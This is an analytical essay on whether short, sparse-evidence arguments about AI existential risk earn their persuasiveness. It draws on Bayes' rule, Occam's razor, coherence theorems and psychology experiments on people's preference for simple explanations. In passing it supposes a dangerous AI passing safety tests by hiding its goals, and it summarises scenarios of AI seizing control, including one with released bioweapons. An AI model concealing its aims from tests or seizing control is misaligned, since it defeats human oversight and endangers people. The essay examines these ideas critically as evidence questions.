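# Do Simple AI Risk Arguments With Little Evidence Persuade More Than They Should?

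## The claim and how it could be tested

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. Informed people disagree widely about how large the risk is. AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments and forecasts about AI, reports that median estimates among AI researchers, forecasters and similar groups are typically 0.4% to 5%. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) writes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, a view the essay argues against.

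Nobody has yet observed an AI that outperforms people at everything, so those who expect disaster and those who expect things to go well both argue largely from reasoning and analogy. These are sparse-evidence arguments, meaning that few direct observations could contradict their key premises. Many people suspect that such arguments are convincing partly because they have very few facts to fit and so seldom conflict with any.

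Long before the current debate, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said in *The Marvels and the Flaws of Intuitive Thinking* (2011) that people's confidence in a belief depends on how well the parts of their story fit together, not on the quality of the evidence. When they have little evidence, little of it conflicts, so the story is coherent. Kahneman gives an example from the Israeli army in *Don’t Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (2011). He and a colleague watched groups of eight officer candidates try to get over a wall with a heavy log, graded each man's leadership, and felt sure of their grades. Every few months they compared the grades with the judgments of commanders at the training school and found that their forecasts were barely better than guesses. Learning this had almost no effect on their confidence about the next batch. Dawes (1999) similarly observed that people readily accept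 a causal story about a single event, while even some professional researchers struggle to reason from overall frequencies.

The army story is good evidence that people can be more confident than their accuracy justifies. It is weaker evidence that having few facts causes that confidence, because nobody compared Kahneman with an assessor who had watched the same men for a month. Kahneman also got feedback from the school, which the AI debate lacks.

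Applied to AI, the suspicion contains three separate claims:

1. Simple arguments persuade people more than complicated ones do. A researcher can test this by giving similar audiences simpler and more complicated versions of a case and comparing how far their beliefs move.
2. Simple arguments persuade because few facts constrain them. Here the researcher has to vary how many known facts the argument must fit, and keep its length, clarity and vividness the same.
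3. The resulting belief goes further than the evidence and reasoning justify. This is unearned persuasiveness, and testing for it takes some standard of how far belief ought to have moved.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A simple argument may persuade listeners because they can follow it, not because facts are missing. It may also be very persuasive and deserve to be, since simplicity sometimes makes a claim more probable.

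### Two short arguments

A minimal argument for catastrophe is that AI will become more capable than people, its goals will differ from ours, and so it will gain control and use that control in ways that are terrible for us. A minimal argument for safety is that engineers have made earlier dangerous technologies safe and will do the same with AI.

| Premise | What people have observed | What the argument infers |
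|---|---|---|
| AI becomes more capable than people | Successive models do better on a widening range of tasks | The growth continues past human level in whatever matters for holding power |
| Its goals differ from ours | Developers train models toward desired behaviour without fully understanding the mechanisms that result | Highly capable systems end up pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare |
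| It gains control | People dominate other species | Superior ability would let AI dominate people in the same way |
| Engineers made earlier technologies safe | Airliners became very safe over several decades | Little; this premise is mostly history |
| They will do so again with AI | Nothing yet about systems more capable than people | Mistakes with AI will be survivable, and slow enough to correct |

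The capability premise has the most observational support. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will surpass humans. Early models failed to count three trophies on a table, but he notes that by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The computer scientist Yann LeCun accepts the capability premise, though he rejects the catastrophe argument. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in all domains, but adds that people "will still be their boss".

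So the disagreement is mostly about goals and control, where the inferences are longer. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists the reasons people give for expecting superhuman systems to pursue goals at all: such behaviour is economically valuable, training may produce it unintentionally, and some theoretical arguments imply that a partly goal-directed system will become more so. Nobody has yet observed this in a superhuman system, so the expectation is an inference, and so is its denial. Pinker objected in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into conquerors. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks conquest is certain, but it doesn't establish how often conquest would happen.

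The safety argument also jumps from one solid premise to its conclusion. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which took decades of careful engineering to make reliable. The magazine's editors inserted a note that this trial and error killed thousands of passengers. In a passage reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun accepts that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and planes have, but says it will not wipe out humanity. The history of aviation can't support the claim about humanity's survival, because no plane crash could have killed everyone. Aviation's record would look the same whether or not AI could. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) raises another doubt about the analogy by suggesting that AI may develop faster than markets and institutions can adapt to it.

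### Four things people mean by "simple"

Both arguments are simple, but "simple" has several meanings, and an argument can be simple in one sense and not in another. In the strict sense, a simple argument relies on few separate unexplained assumptions. An argument can also be simple because it takes few words to state, gives few details about how events unfold, or has few supporting facts.

People often confuse an argument's length with the number of assumptions it makes. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, an online post, says a good argument should fit in a sentence or two, because a longer one has more details that must be true. Extra assumptions do make an argument less probable, but its word count doesn't show how many it makes. "AI will take over" is four words long and still needs every premise in the catastrophe argument. Writing those premises out makes the case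 longer without making it less probable. "We have always managed before" is also short, but it relies on the unstated assumption that mistakes will be survivable.

An argument can also be detailed without facts to support it. Pinker's essay opens with a passage from "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with Alexander as a coauthor. In mid-2030 an AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Nothing observed by 2025 favoured a chemical trigger over some other method, or mid-2030 over 2034. The trends in AI ability behind the wider scenario don't bear on these details.

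Different senses of the word predict different test results. If people prefer arguments with few details, the bare catastrophe argument should convince them more than "AI 2027" does. But psychologists who study scenarios have often found that added detail makes an event seem more likely, which suggests that "AI 2027" should be more convincing. And if arguments persuade because few facts constrain them, as Kahneman's account suggests, both versions could persuade people for the same reason, and comparing them would not test that explanation.

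### How far should a belief move?

The third claim, about excess, needs some arithmetic. One piece is the multiplication rule. The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The short essay *The basic case for doom* applies it to a four-premise argument. It gives the premises probabilities of 50%, 60%, 30% and 70%, which multiply to about 6%, so the premises are improbable together even though each is at least fairly plausible alone. The calculation works only if each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the 70% must be the probability of the last premise given the first three.

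The rule also applies to reassuring arguments. Someone who is 90% sure that mistakes with AI will be survivable, and 90% sure that engineers will then correct them in time, should be 81% sure of both. Neither product gives the overall risk. The 6% covers one route to disaster, and there may be others. The remaining 19% in the safety case is not the chance of catastrophe, because things could still go well for some other reason.

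The other piece concerns evidence. A listener's prior probability is the probability they give a claim before hearing something new. The likelihood ratio states how many times more probable the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless for deciding the matter. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief, and it is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

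Suppose a listener thinks catastrophe has a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then hears evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. The evidence should raise their odds to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. If they end up at 60% instead, they have gone 35 percentage points too far and treated the evidence as though its ratio were 13.5.

Suppose the same listener instead hears evidence that is three times as probable if AI turns out safe. They should drop from 10% to about 3.6%. If they drop to 1%, they have treated the evidence as 11 times as probable if AI turns out safe, even though the excess drop is under three percentage points. A study that measures only percentage points will tend to miss overreaction to reassurance among people who weren't very worried to begin with.

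### Why the gap is hard to measure

In a laboratory, the experimenter can set the likelihood ratio. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, told participants that two possibilities were equally likely and then showed them one signal of known reliability. If the signal was right 55% of the time, participants should have given a 55% probability to the possibility it indicated. In the simplest version, 500 people saw signals of 16 different strengths. They moved their estimates too far from 50% when reliability was below 60%, and they treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. When reliability was two thirds or higher, they moved their estimates too little.

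The experiment gives reason to expect overreaction to AI risk arguments only if those arguments are weak evidence, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how weak they are. In it, people underreacted to signals that were right 75% of the time, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3 with even starting odds.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run an AI company and so have a stake in the answer, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a leading book on AI catastrophe is not filled with the evidence its title would lead one to expect. A listener might move from 10% to 25% after hearing the case for catastrophe. A reader who thinks the case adds nothing will set the likelihood ratio at 1 and conclude that the listener went 15 points too far. At a ratio of 3, the listener got it exactly right, and at a ratio of 10, they should have reached about 53%. The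 listener's behaviour is the same in each case, so no experiment on the listener can settle which reader has the right ratio.

Arguments can also overlap, unlike a single signal in an experiment. AI Impacts notes that the entries on its list often describe the same scenario or rely on the same evidence. When the list appeared on a discussion forum, commenters considered asking readers for a likelihood ratio for each argument, and one objected that the ratios aren't independent. Two independent arguments with a ratio of 3 each should take a listener from 10% to 50%, but only to 25% if the second just rephrases the first.

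Some tests don't need an agreed ratio. Augenblick and colleagues used one on betting and financial markets, where the true strength of each piece of news is unknown. Someone who updates correctly should, on average, change their mind only as much as they reduce their uncertainty. (Formally, the expected sum of squared changes in belief equals the expected fall in p(1 − p), where p is the probability they give the event.) A person who moves from 10% to 60% and back has changed their mind a lot without becoming any less uncertain. A careful reasoner can do that once, but a population that does it habitually is overreacting. The test needs repeated estimates from many people or about many questions, so it can't show that one listener was wrong to change their mind on one occasion.

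An easier check uses the multiplication rule. Adding an event to a story can never make the story more probable, so anyone who rates the longer version as more probable has made a mistake, whatever the right likelihood ratio is. However, the check catches only that kind of error.

The remaining option is to wait and see who was right. Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate with money at stake and an audience vote. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) replied that bets should be over "verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion". That is sound, since persuading an audience is no evidence of being correct, but nobody can collect on a bet about extinction. The bets would have to be about nearer events, such as what AI systems can do in two years or how they behave in tests, and the two sides would still need to agree on how much those events bear on the risk of extinction.

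## When a simple argument deserves more belief

Some simple arguments deserve the extra belief people give them, because an argument with fewer premises has fewer ways to fail. By the multiplication rule, someone who is 90% sure of each of six premises, given the ones before it, should be only 53% sure that all six are true.

However, having fewer premises helps only if someone has removed an assumption. People can also shorten a list of premises just by merging them. For example, "AI will have goals that differ from ours" and "AI will act on its goals" can become "AI will act on goals that differ from ours", which can't be more probable than either of the original premises.

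### Narrow predictions

Occam's razor is the advice to accept the simplest explanation that fits the facts. The physicist David MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, argues that this advice follows from probability theory. A theory has a total probability of 100% to divide among the results it allows, so the fewer it allows, the more probability it can give each one. When two theories both fit what happened, the one that allows fewer results usually gave that outcome a higher probability.

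MacKay's example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" produces it, but so does a cubic formula with fractions in it, which gives −19.9 as the next number. MacKay starts with even odds between two families of rules, "add a whole number" and cubic. A rule in the first family needs a first number and a step, and if each could be any whole number from −50 to 50, the chance of getting this sequence is about 1 in 10,000. A cubic rule needs a first number and three fractions, and the chance is about 2.5 in a trillion. The sequence therefore moves the odds to about forty million to one in favour of the simpler family. Allowing a different set of fractions would change that figure, but the odds would still favour the simpler family.

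A coin example gives a more modest result. The simple theory is that the coin is fair. The flexible theory is that it has some unknown bias, with every chance of heads from 0% to 100% equally likely beforehand. If the coin is fair, the probability of 6 heads in 10 tosses is 210/1,024, or 0.205. Under the flexible theory, averaging over all the possible biases makes every total from 0 to 10 heads equally likely, so the probability of 6 heads is 1/11, or 0.091.

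So 6 heads favours the fair coin by about 2.3 to 1, even though a coin with a 60% bias fits the result better (it gives 6 heads with probability 0.251). The flexible theory's figure is an average that also counts biases such as 5% and 95%, which make 6 heads very unlikely. With 8 heads, the fair coin's figure drops to 0.044 while the flexible theory's stays at 0.091, which favours the flexible theory by about 2.1 to 1. Someone who started at even odds should be 69% confident that the coin is fair after 6 heads, and 33% confident after 8.

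| Tosses | Heads | Probability if fair | Probability if bias unknown | Which theory gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 10 | 5 | 0.246 | 0.091 | Fair, by 2.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.205 | 0.091 | Fair, by 2.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.044 | 0.091 | Unknown bias, by 2.1 to 1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.080 | 0.0099 | Fair, by 8 to 1 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.0108 | 0.0099 | Fair, by 1.1 to 1 |

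The simple theory gains no support from zero tosses or one, and even a perfect result after ten tosses favors it by only 2.7 to 1. The four numbers supported "add 4" much more strongly because each could have been many other numbers. So a theory's support depends on how easily the facts could have contradicted it, and the number of facts is only a rough guide to that. In a short blog post, Cook (2011) similarly argues that a straight line deserves more credit than a cubic curve when both fit the data, because the line is easier to prove wrong.

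Someone can also favour simple theories before seeing any data, perhaps because simple theories have done well in the past. MacKay allows for this but treats it separately, as part of the prior probability. Anyone who prefers a simple account of AI's future before any of that account's predictions have come true is relying entirely on that prior.

### Forecasting from few facts

There is also a practical reason to use simple models when data are scarce, and it can apply even when the simple model is false. Statisticians divide a forecasting method's expected error into bias, which is how far off the method is on average, and variance, which is how much its answers change with the particular data that happen to come in:

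expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise that no method can remove

Suppose a coin comes up heads 60% of the time and somebody has to estimate that figure from ten tosses. If they ignore the tosses and always say 50%, they are off by 0.1, so their squared error is 0.01. Reporting the observed share of heads is right on average, but its expected squared error is its variance, 0.6 × 0.4 / 10, or 0.024. Always saying 50% is therefore more accurate on average with ten tosses. The two methods have equal expected error at 24 tosses, and with more tosses the observed share is more accurate.

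This bias–variance trade-off explains why scientists with few data are wary of adding adjustable quantities to a model. In *Bayes’ Razor*, the blogger telescoper (2011) similarly argues on Bayesian grounds that we should prefer the simpler model if an extra quantity improves the fit only slightly or the data are noisy. MacKay warns that always picking the best-fitting model leads to complicated models that predict new data badly.

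But the simple method has to be roughly right. If the coin's true chance of heads is 80%, always saying 50% has a squared error of 0.09, and the observed share of heads has a lower error on average from the second toss on. More tosses would reveal the bias in a guess about a coin, but we can't run repeated trials of human extinction, so nobody knows how biased a crude forecast of it is. The trade-off also doesn't favour either side of the AI debate, because "AI will take over" and "we will manage" are equally crude.

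### Arguments that forbid nothing

A theory gets credit for its predictions only if they could have failed. In *Conspiracy Theories*, the physicist David Deutsch (2025) discusses theories whose predictions can't fail. If conspirators arrange for everything to look just as it would without them, he points out, we would never know if there were no conspiracy. He adds that people can invent an unlimited number of such theories, all contradicting one another. This limits how probable any of them can be. If ten incompatible stories fit the facts equally well, and nobody had a reason to prefer one beforehand, none of them can be more than 10% likely.

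People on both sides of the AI debate can make the mistake of counting opposite results as support for the same view. One person counts an AI's bad behaviour in a safety test as proof of danger, and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding its goals. Another counts each accident as proof that engineers learn from accidents, and each year without an accident as proof that they have already learned. Both violate Bayes' rule, because if one result of a test makes a claim more probable, the opposite result has to make it less probable.

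The two changes can be very unequal, however. Suppose a dangerous model would pass a test 90% of the time, because it can usually conceal its aims, and a safe model would pass 99% of the time. A failure should multiply the odds of danger by ten, and a pass should reduce them by only about 9%. So it is legitimate to object that a dangerous model would probably pass too, but this only shows that a pass is weak evidence of safety, not that it is evidence of danger.

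An argument that is compatible with any observation may still be true, but its support has to come from something other than successful predictions, such as the prior probability of its premises.

### When coherence is evidence

People are sometimes right to feel sure when the parts of a story fit together, despite Kahneman's warning about that feeling. The philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report is weak evidence alone, but witnesses who were lying or guessing would be unlikely to choose the same story, because there are so many false ones they could tell.

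Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects, and each witness has a 10% chance of having recognised the culprit and otherwise names a suspect at random. One witness who names John raises the probability of his guilt from 1% to 11%. A second witness who independently names him raises it to 60%, and a third to 95%. The probability stays at 11% if the later witnesses are only repeating the first, and at 1% if every witness is guessing, however many of them agree.

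Philosophers argued about the guessing case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, the philosopher Erik Olsson describes how Laurence BonJour claimed that enough agreement could support a story even if no single report had any credibility. Michael Huemer argued against this in 1997, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. If the witnesses are independent and each report alone is worthless, all of them together are worthless too. (Huemer later decided that his argument was mistaken, because he no longer accepted the usual definitions of independence and of having no credibility.)

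Even when sources are independent and somewhat credible, a more coherent set of claims isn't always more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove this without defining coherence exactly. They assume only that it depends on the probabilities of the claims and that it ranks all sets of claims in a single order. They consider the second assumption less secure, because it may not always make sense to call one set more coherent than another. Their example has two sets of three claims, with a separate source reporting each claim. The upper rows of this table give the probabilities before anyone hears the reports.

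| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| All true, after reports with a likelihood ratio of 10 each | 61% | 65% |
| All true, after reports with a likelihood ratio of 2 each | 17% | 15% |

Good sources rarely make even one mistake, so the main danger is that exactly one claim is false, and this is less likely in set B. Poor sources can easily make two mistakes, so B's 70% chance of exactly two false claims counts heavily against it. The rule that more coherence means more truth therefore fails whichever set is called more coherent. It fails with good sources if that set is A, and with poor sources if it is B.

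Olsson's own impossibility theorem needs only two witnesses who say the same thing and whose reliability is uncertain. With the suspects, for example, agreement is more striking when there are ten than when there are two, because witnesses who guess will agree less often, but it isn't always more believable. If each witness has a 10% chance of having recognised the culprit and both name John, he is 60% likely to be guilty when there are two suspects and only 33% likely when there are ten. If each has a 50% chance, he is 90% likely to be guilty with two suspects and 93% likely with ten.

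These theorems show that a more coherent set of claims isn't always more probable, but coherence can still be a useful sign of truth. Olsson mentions computer simulations by Angere in which the more coherent set was usually also the more probable one, on almost all the established measures of coherence. Incoherence is also often a good reason to reconsider.

With AI risk arguments, independence is the condition that people are most likely to overlook. Olsson discusses an example in which one person says that Tweety is a bird and another says that Tweety can't fly, which seems odd until a third says that Tweety is a penguin. The fit between these reports is evidence if the third person has seen Tweety, but not if a listener invented the penguin to reconcile the other two. The invention makes the story more coherent without adding any information. The premises of a single author's argument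 are more like the invented penguin, since the author chose them to fit. Five researchers who all learned the case for catastrophe from one book, or five engineers who are all thinking of aviation, also provide closer to one independent report than five.

### How much evidence there is

Before any tosses, a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias each have a 50% chance of landing heads. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, the fair coin's chance is still 50%, but the other coin's is now 75%. The economist John Maynard Keynes said such cases differ in "weight", the amount of relevant evidence behind an argument, whichever way that evidence points. Philosophers have no accepted way to measure weight. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, defends a proposal to measure it by the imprecision of the probability that the evidence supports.

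A single percentage doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Two people may both put AI catastrophe at 10%, one after examining a great deal of evidence and the other after hearing one short argument. The second person isn't necessarily wrong, but should usually expect to change their estimate more when they learn the next relevant fact. If they feel as settled as the first person, they are overconfident, even though their estimates are the same.

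Giving an argument little weight doesn't determine what probability of doom to start from. In the replies to *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, one commenter sets the base rate at about 50% "for sheer lack of evidence either way" and counts permanent dystopias as doom. That figure depends on dividing the future into two outcomes. If we instead treat extinction, permanent dystopia and a good future as equally likely, the probability of doom is 67%. The post itself starts from a prediction market at 13%, which at least draws on many people's judgment, though they have hardly any direct observations either.

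### Lovely explanations and clear ones

The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation, which is most probably true, from the loveliest, which would give us the most understanding if it were true. *Inference to the Best Explanation* (Lipton, 2000) illustrates how an explanation can be very likely correct yet explain almost nothing with the old claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power".

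Lipton thinks that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and that lovely explanations tend to have better support. His example is Ignaz Semmelweis's investigation of childbed fever in the nineteenth century. Almost all the women who caught it were in one of the hospital's two maternity wards. Bad air over the whole district couldn't explain that difference, but the arrival of medical students in that ward straight from autopsies could. Semmelweis had the students disinfect their hands, and that ward's excess of fever disappeared. His explanation was simple and gave a mechanism, and it also accounted for the difference between the wards and the change after disinfection, either of which could easily have gone against it.

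An explanation can be lovely without any such test. Lipton writes, as quoted in Apologetics315's *Book Review* (2010), that likeliness depends on all the available evidence and loveliness doesn't, or at least not in the same way, so an explanation can stay attractive even when evidence is missing. If superior intelligence always brings control, we can explain why people dominate other species and also predict what AI will do. The principle that engineers always make dangerous technologies safe would explain modern aviation and imply that we needn't worry about AI. Neither principle becomes more probable because it would explain so much. Following Semmelweis's method more closely would mean asking whether more capable models resist correction more than weaker models with similar training, or why some technologies became safe sooner than others.

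The attraction may also affect when people stop looking for evidence. Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, reasons that nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a quick signal that they have thought about a matter enough. Nguyen suggests that one such signal is the feeling of clarity people get when ideas fall into place and new explanations come easily. Someone who wants to mislead people can therefore design a set of beliefs to produce that feeling before anyone finds the flaws. They also have an advantage over honest inquirers, because they can make their account clearer without keeping it accurate.

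Nguyen's idea that a satisfying theory makes people stop asking questions is close to the suspicion that arguments persuade because few facts constrain them, and it adds a possible mechanism. Listeners may never notice that facts are missing, because everything already seems clear. Nguyen calls the idea a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. Some of the evidence for it concerns only how easy something is to process, such as findings that people are more inclined to believe statements in a legible font. Those findings don't show that a satisfying theory makes people stop asking questions. A direct test would compare how much further information people request after hearing a clear argument and after a muddled one of equal merit.

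Trusting clarity can be reasonable. Nguyen cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach which concludes that ease of understanding is a useful guide to truth where people meet more true statements than false ones. Clarity is most likely to mislead in subjects where errors are hard to see. A bad theory of superhuman AI, unlike a bad theory of bridge-building, may have no visible consequences for years. Numbers can also create a false sense of clarity. One of Nguyen's examples is the Human Development Index, which reduces a country's quality of life to one score. A single "probability of doom" is appealing for much the same reason, and it also hides the judgments behind it.

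### Does a good argument fit in a sentence or two?

*Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* says that a strong argument must fit in a sentence or two, and that each claim in it must be self-evident or backed by evidence. It gives a sensible reason for brevity. Anyone can examine one argument on its merits, but a list of a hundred may only show that its compiler collected points for one side, and an opponent could compile a hundred for the other. This justifies distrusting long lists, but it doesn't justify trusting short arguments, since someone may have selected those just as carefully.

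The post's own examples count against the rule. The author dismisses as weak the argument that AI will be powerful, powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and so AI could doom us all. That argument fits easily into two sentences, so the limit on length doesn't exclude it. Only the demand for evidence does, because the argument gives no evidence that "could" means more than a remote possibility.

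The author's example of a good short argument is that nuclear power looks more expensive than solar only because regulators require it to be as safe as possible. This omits at least one essential premise, that regulation accounts for enough of nuclear's cost to explain the gap. The author partly concedes this by listing the share of cost due to regulation as something a critic might ask about. An expert may be able to supply the missing figure, but the argument looks complete to everyone else.

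Several commenters replied that how long an argument has to be depends on what the speaker and listener already agree on. One suggested imagining the argument with every necessary step and nothing else, and judging that version. Another pointed out that extra sentences often only clarify which claim the speaker means, so they don't add anything that could be false. How to estimate and combine the necessary steps is a separate dispute.

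The same test applies to short arguments for safety. In the discussion below the post, its author puts the chance of doom at under 1% if human-level AI arrives after 2040, assuming that another decade with near-human systems would let people work out how to control them. This one-sentence argument depends on control methods continuing to work on systems more capable than the ones people practised on, and on developers using those methods.

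The argument also contains an arithmetic mistake, despite being short. The author counts all the weak arguments together as one bit of evidence, a likelihood ratio of 2, and says this would move a 13% estimate to 30%. Doubling odds of 13 to 87 gives 26 to 87, which is 23%.

### A test for earned simplicity

To decide whether an argument's simplicity is a reason to believe it, we need to list every premise it needs, including those its author thought too obvious to mention, and do the same for its strongest rival. This takes some judgment, since the number of premises can depend on the wording, and *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* warns that it is often hard to tell which of two hypotheses is simpler. We then need an observation that could have turned out differently and that the argument made more probable than its rival did. The likelihood ratio of that observation measures how much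 it supports the argument over its rival. Reports from the same source count once. Without such an observation, the argument should keep whatever probability its premises had beforehand, and being short, clear or coherent should not raise it.

The claim that AI models will keep becoming more capable passes this test because it ruled out a long halt in progress, and progress has continued. That success doesn't automatically support the rest of the argument for catastrophe. Suppose someone gave the capability premise a 50% chance of being true and, if it was true, gave the remaining premises a 10% chance of all being true. The whole argument then had a probability of 5%. If years of progress raise the capability premise to 90%, that probability rises to 9%, and even certainty about capability would raise it only to 10%. To go higher, a listener needs evidence about AI's goals or about people's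 ability to keep control. The case for safety has the same kind of limit. Even if someone is certain that engineers made airliners safe, the argument can't be more probable than its premise that mistakes with AI will be survivable.

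## Experiments on simple explanations and incomplete evidence

Simple explanations sometimes deserve extra belief, so psychologists need cases with a correct answer to test whether people trust simple explanations too much. They have created such cases by inventing diseases and telling people how common each one is. Other researchers have measured how sure people become when they hear only part of the evidence. None of these experiments concerned AI, but they are relevant to the claims that simple arguments persuade people more and that this happens because few facts constrain such arguments.

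### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to imagine being doctors on the planet Zorg. An alien, Treda, has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Treda could therefore have Tritchet's syndrome, or both Morad's disease and a Humel infection. The students chose the explanation they found most satisfying.

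In the first of four experiments, Lombrozo didn't say how common the diseases were, and 96% of the students given this problem chose the single disease. That was reasonable, because an alien is more likely to have one disease than two if all three are equally rare.

In the second experiment, 144 students also learned how common each disease was. In one version, 50 of 750 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, 268 had one of the other two diseases, and 280 had the other. The chance that an alien has the single disease is 6.7%. If the other two occur independently, the chance of having both is 268/750 × 280/750, or 13.3%. The pair is twice as probable, but 67% of the students still chose the single disease.

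In Lombrozo's third experiment, 108 students watched pictures of aliens testing positive or negative instead of reading the figures. The table shows the share of students who chose the single disease in each experiment. The last column shows the expected share if students had no preference for simplicity and chose each explanation as often as it would be true.

| Odds of one disease against two | Chose one, from written figures | Chose one, from pictures | Expected with no preference |
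|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% | 47% |
| 2 to 3 | 61% | not tested | 40% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% | 9% |

A student who calculated correctly and always picked the likelier explanation would choose the pair in every row except the first.

Lombrozo estimates from the written version that the students acted as though the single disease had started out about four times as probable as the pair (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). By Bayes' rule, when the true odds of the single disease against the pair are 1 to 2, multiplying by four gives 2 to 1, or 67%, which is the share of students who chose the single disease. The pair had to be roughly four times as probable before students were as likely to choose it as the single disease.

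This figure describes the group and may not describe any one student. If each student picked whichever explanation seemed more likely, the shares measure how many students answered wrong, not how far off each student's belief was. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main cause of the wrong answers. In a separate problem, 69% of students correctly calculated the probability of two events occurring together, and they were hardly more likely than the others to choose the pair.

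Students who chose the simple explanation also tended to misremember the evidence. In the picture experiment, about 7% of the aliens had the single disease. When the pair of diseases was twice as probable as the single disease, students who chose the pair recalled 8% on average, while students who chose the single disease recalled 19%.

In the fourth experiment, the preference mostly disappeared when Lombrozo told students that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases and 50 had the single one. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of the earlier students, who had the same frequencies but would have had to multiply to get the total for the pair. Another group didn't get the total either, but had to choose the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one. In that group 46% chose the single disease, which isn't reliably different from 61%. The experiment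 had only 48 students, but the drop to 17% is large, and it suggests that people rely on simplicity mainly when they don't have a clear probability.

### Which causes people count

Lombrozo counted every cause in an explanation, but later experiments in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo, 2017) suggest that people count only the causes that are themselves unexplained. In one version of the task, Treda's symptoms appear only when an alien has both Tritchet's and Morad's disease. An alien can develop these two independently, or get both from Hummel's disease. Including Hummel's disease in the explanation raises the number of causes from two to three, but lowers the number of unexplained causes from two to one. Most participants (83%) chose the explanation with three causes.

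The negative wording of the two-cause option does not seem to explain this result. That option said that Treda "does not have" Hummel's disease, and negative statements can be harder to follow. But the same wording appeared in another version, in which Hummel's disease leads to Tritchet's disease and Tritchet's disease alone causes the symptoms. Both options then had one unexplained cause, and participants divided about evenly, with 44% choosing the longer one.

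Only 36 people took part in that experiment, but 291 took part in the next, in which they also saw how often the diseases occurred together. They acted as if they had given the explanation with one unexplained cause a 69% probability before seeing any frequencies. A third experiment changed the order of the questions to test where the memory errors come from. When the evidence didn't favour the simpler explanation, people who chose it remembered the evidence less accurately if they had made the choice before reporting what they saw. So committing to an explanation probably causes some of the distortion. Roughly half of the people recruited failed checks on their reading and Pacer and Lombrozo excluded them, so these results describe careful readers.

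Counting unexplained causes is close to the strict sense of simplicity, and by this count a long explanation can be simple. Suppose someone says that superhuman intelligence gives AI better weapons and better powers of persuasion, which together give it control. Only the intelligence is left unexplained. Similarly, the claim that good engineering practice leads to better testing and quicker repairs, which together keep AI safe, leaves only the engineering practice unexplained. If people judge arguments about the future as they judge diagnoses, both accounts should appeal to them despite the number of steps.

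People also pay too little attention to causes that an explanation rules out, according to Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*. One of their examples is an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears make a clock run slow, and a winding malfunction makes it skip. Participants compared two complete descriptions of the clock:

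- misplaced spring-plugs, without worn gears or a winding malfunction
- worn gears and a winding malfunction, without misplaced spring-plugs

If each fault independently affects 20% of clocks, the one-fault description is four times as probable as the two-fault description. If each affects 80%, the result reverses because most clocks have any given fault. The probability of one fault and two absences is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%, while that of two faults and one absence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%.

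People who judged the absences correctly would therefore have preferred the simple explanation when faults were rare and the two-fault one just as strongly when faults were common. On average, participants preferred the simple explanation in both cases, scoring 1.8 when faults were rare and 1.1 when they were common, on a scale from −5 (strongest preference for the complex explanation) to 5 (strongest preference for the simple one). Among the 96 people whose pattern of answers Vrantsidis and Lombrozo could classify, 43% always preferred the simple explanation and 14% switched as they should have.

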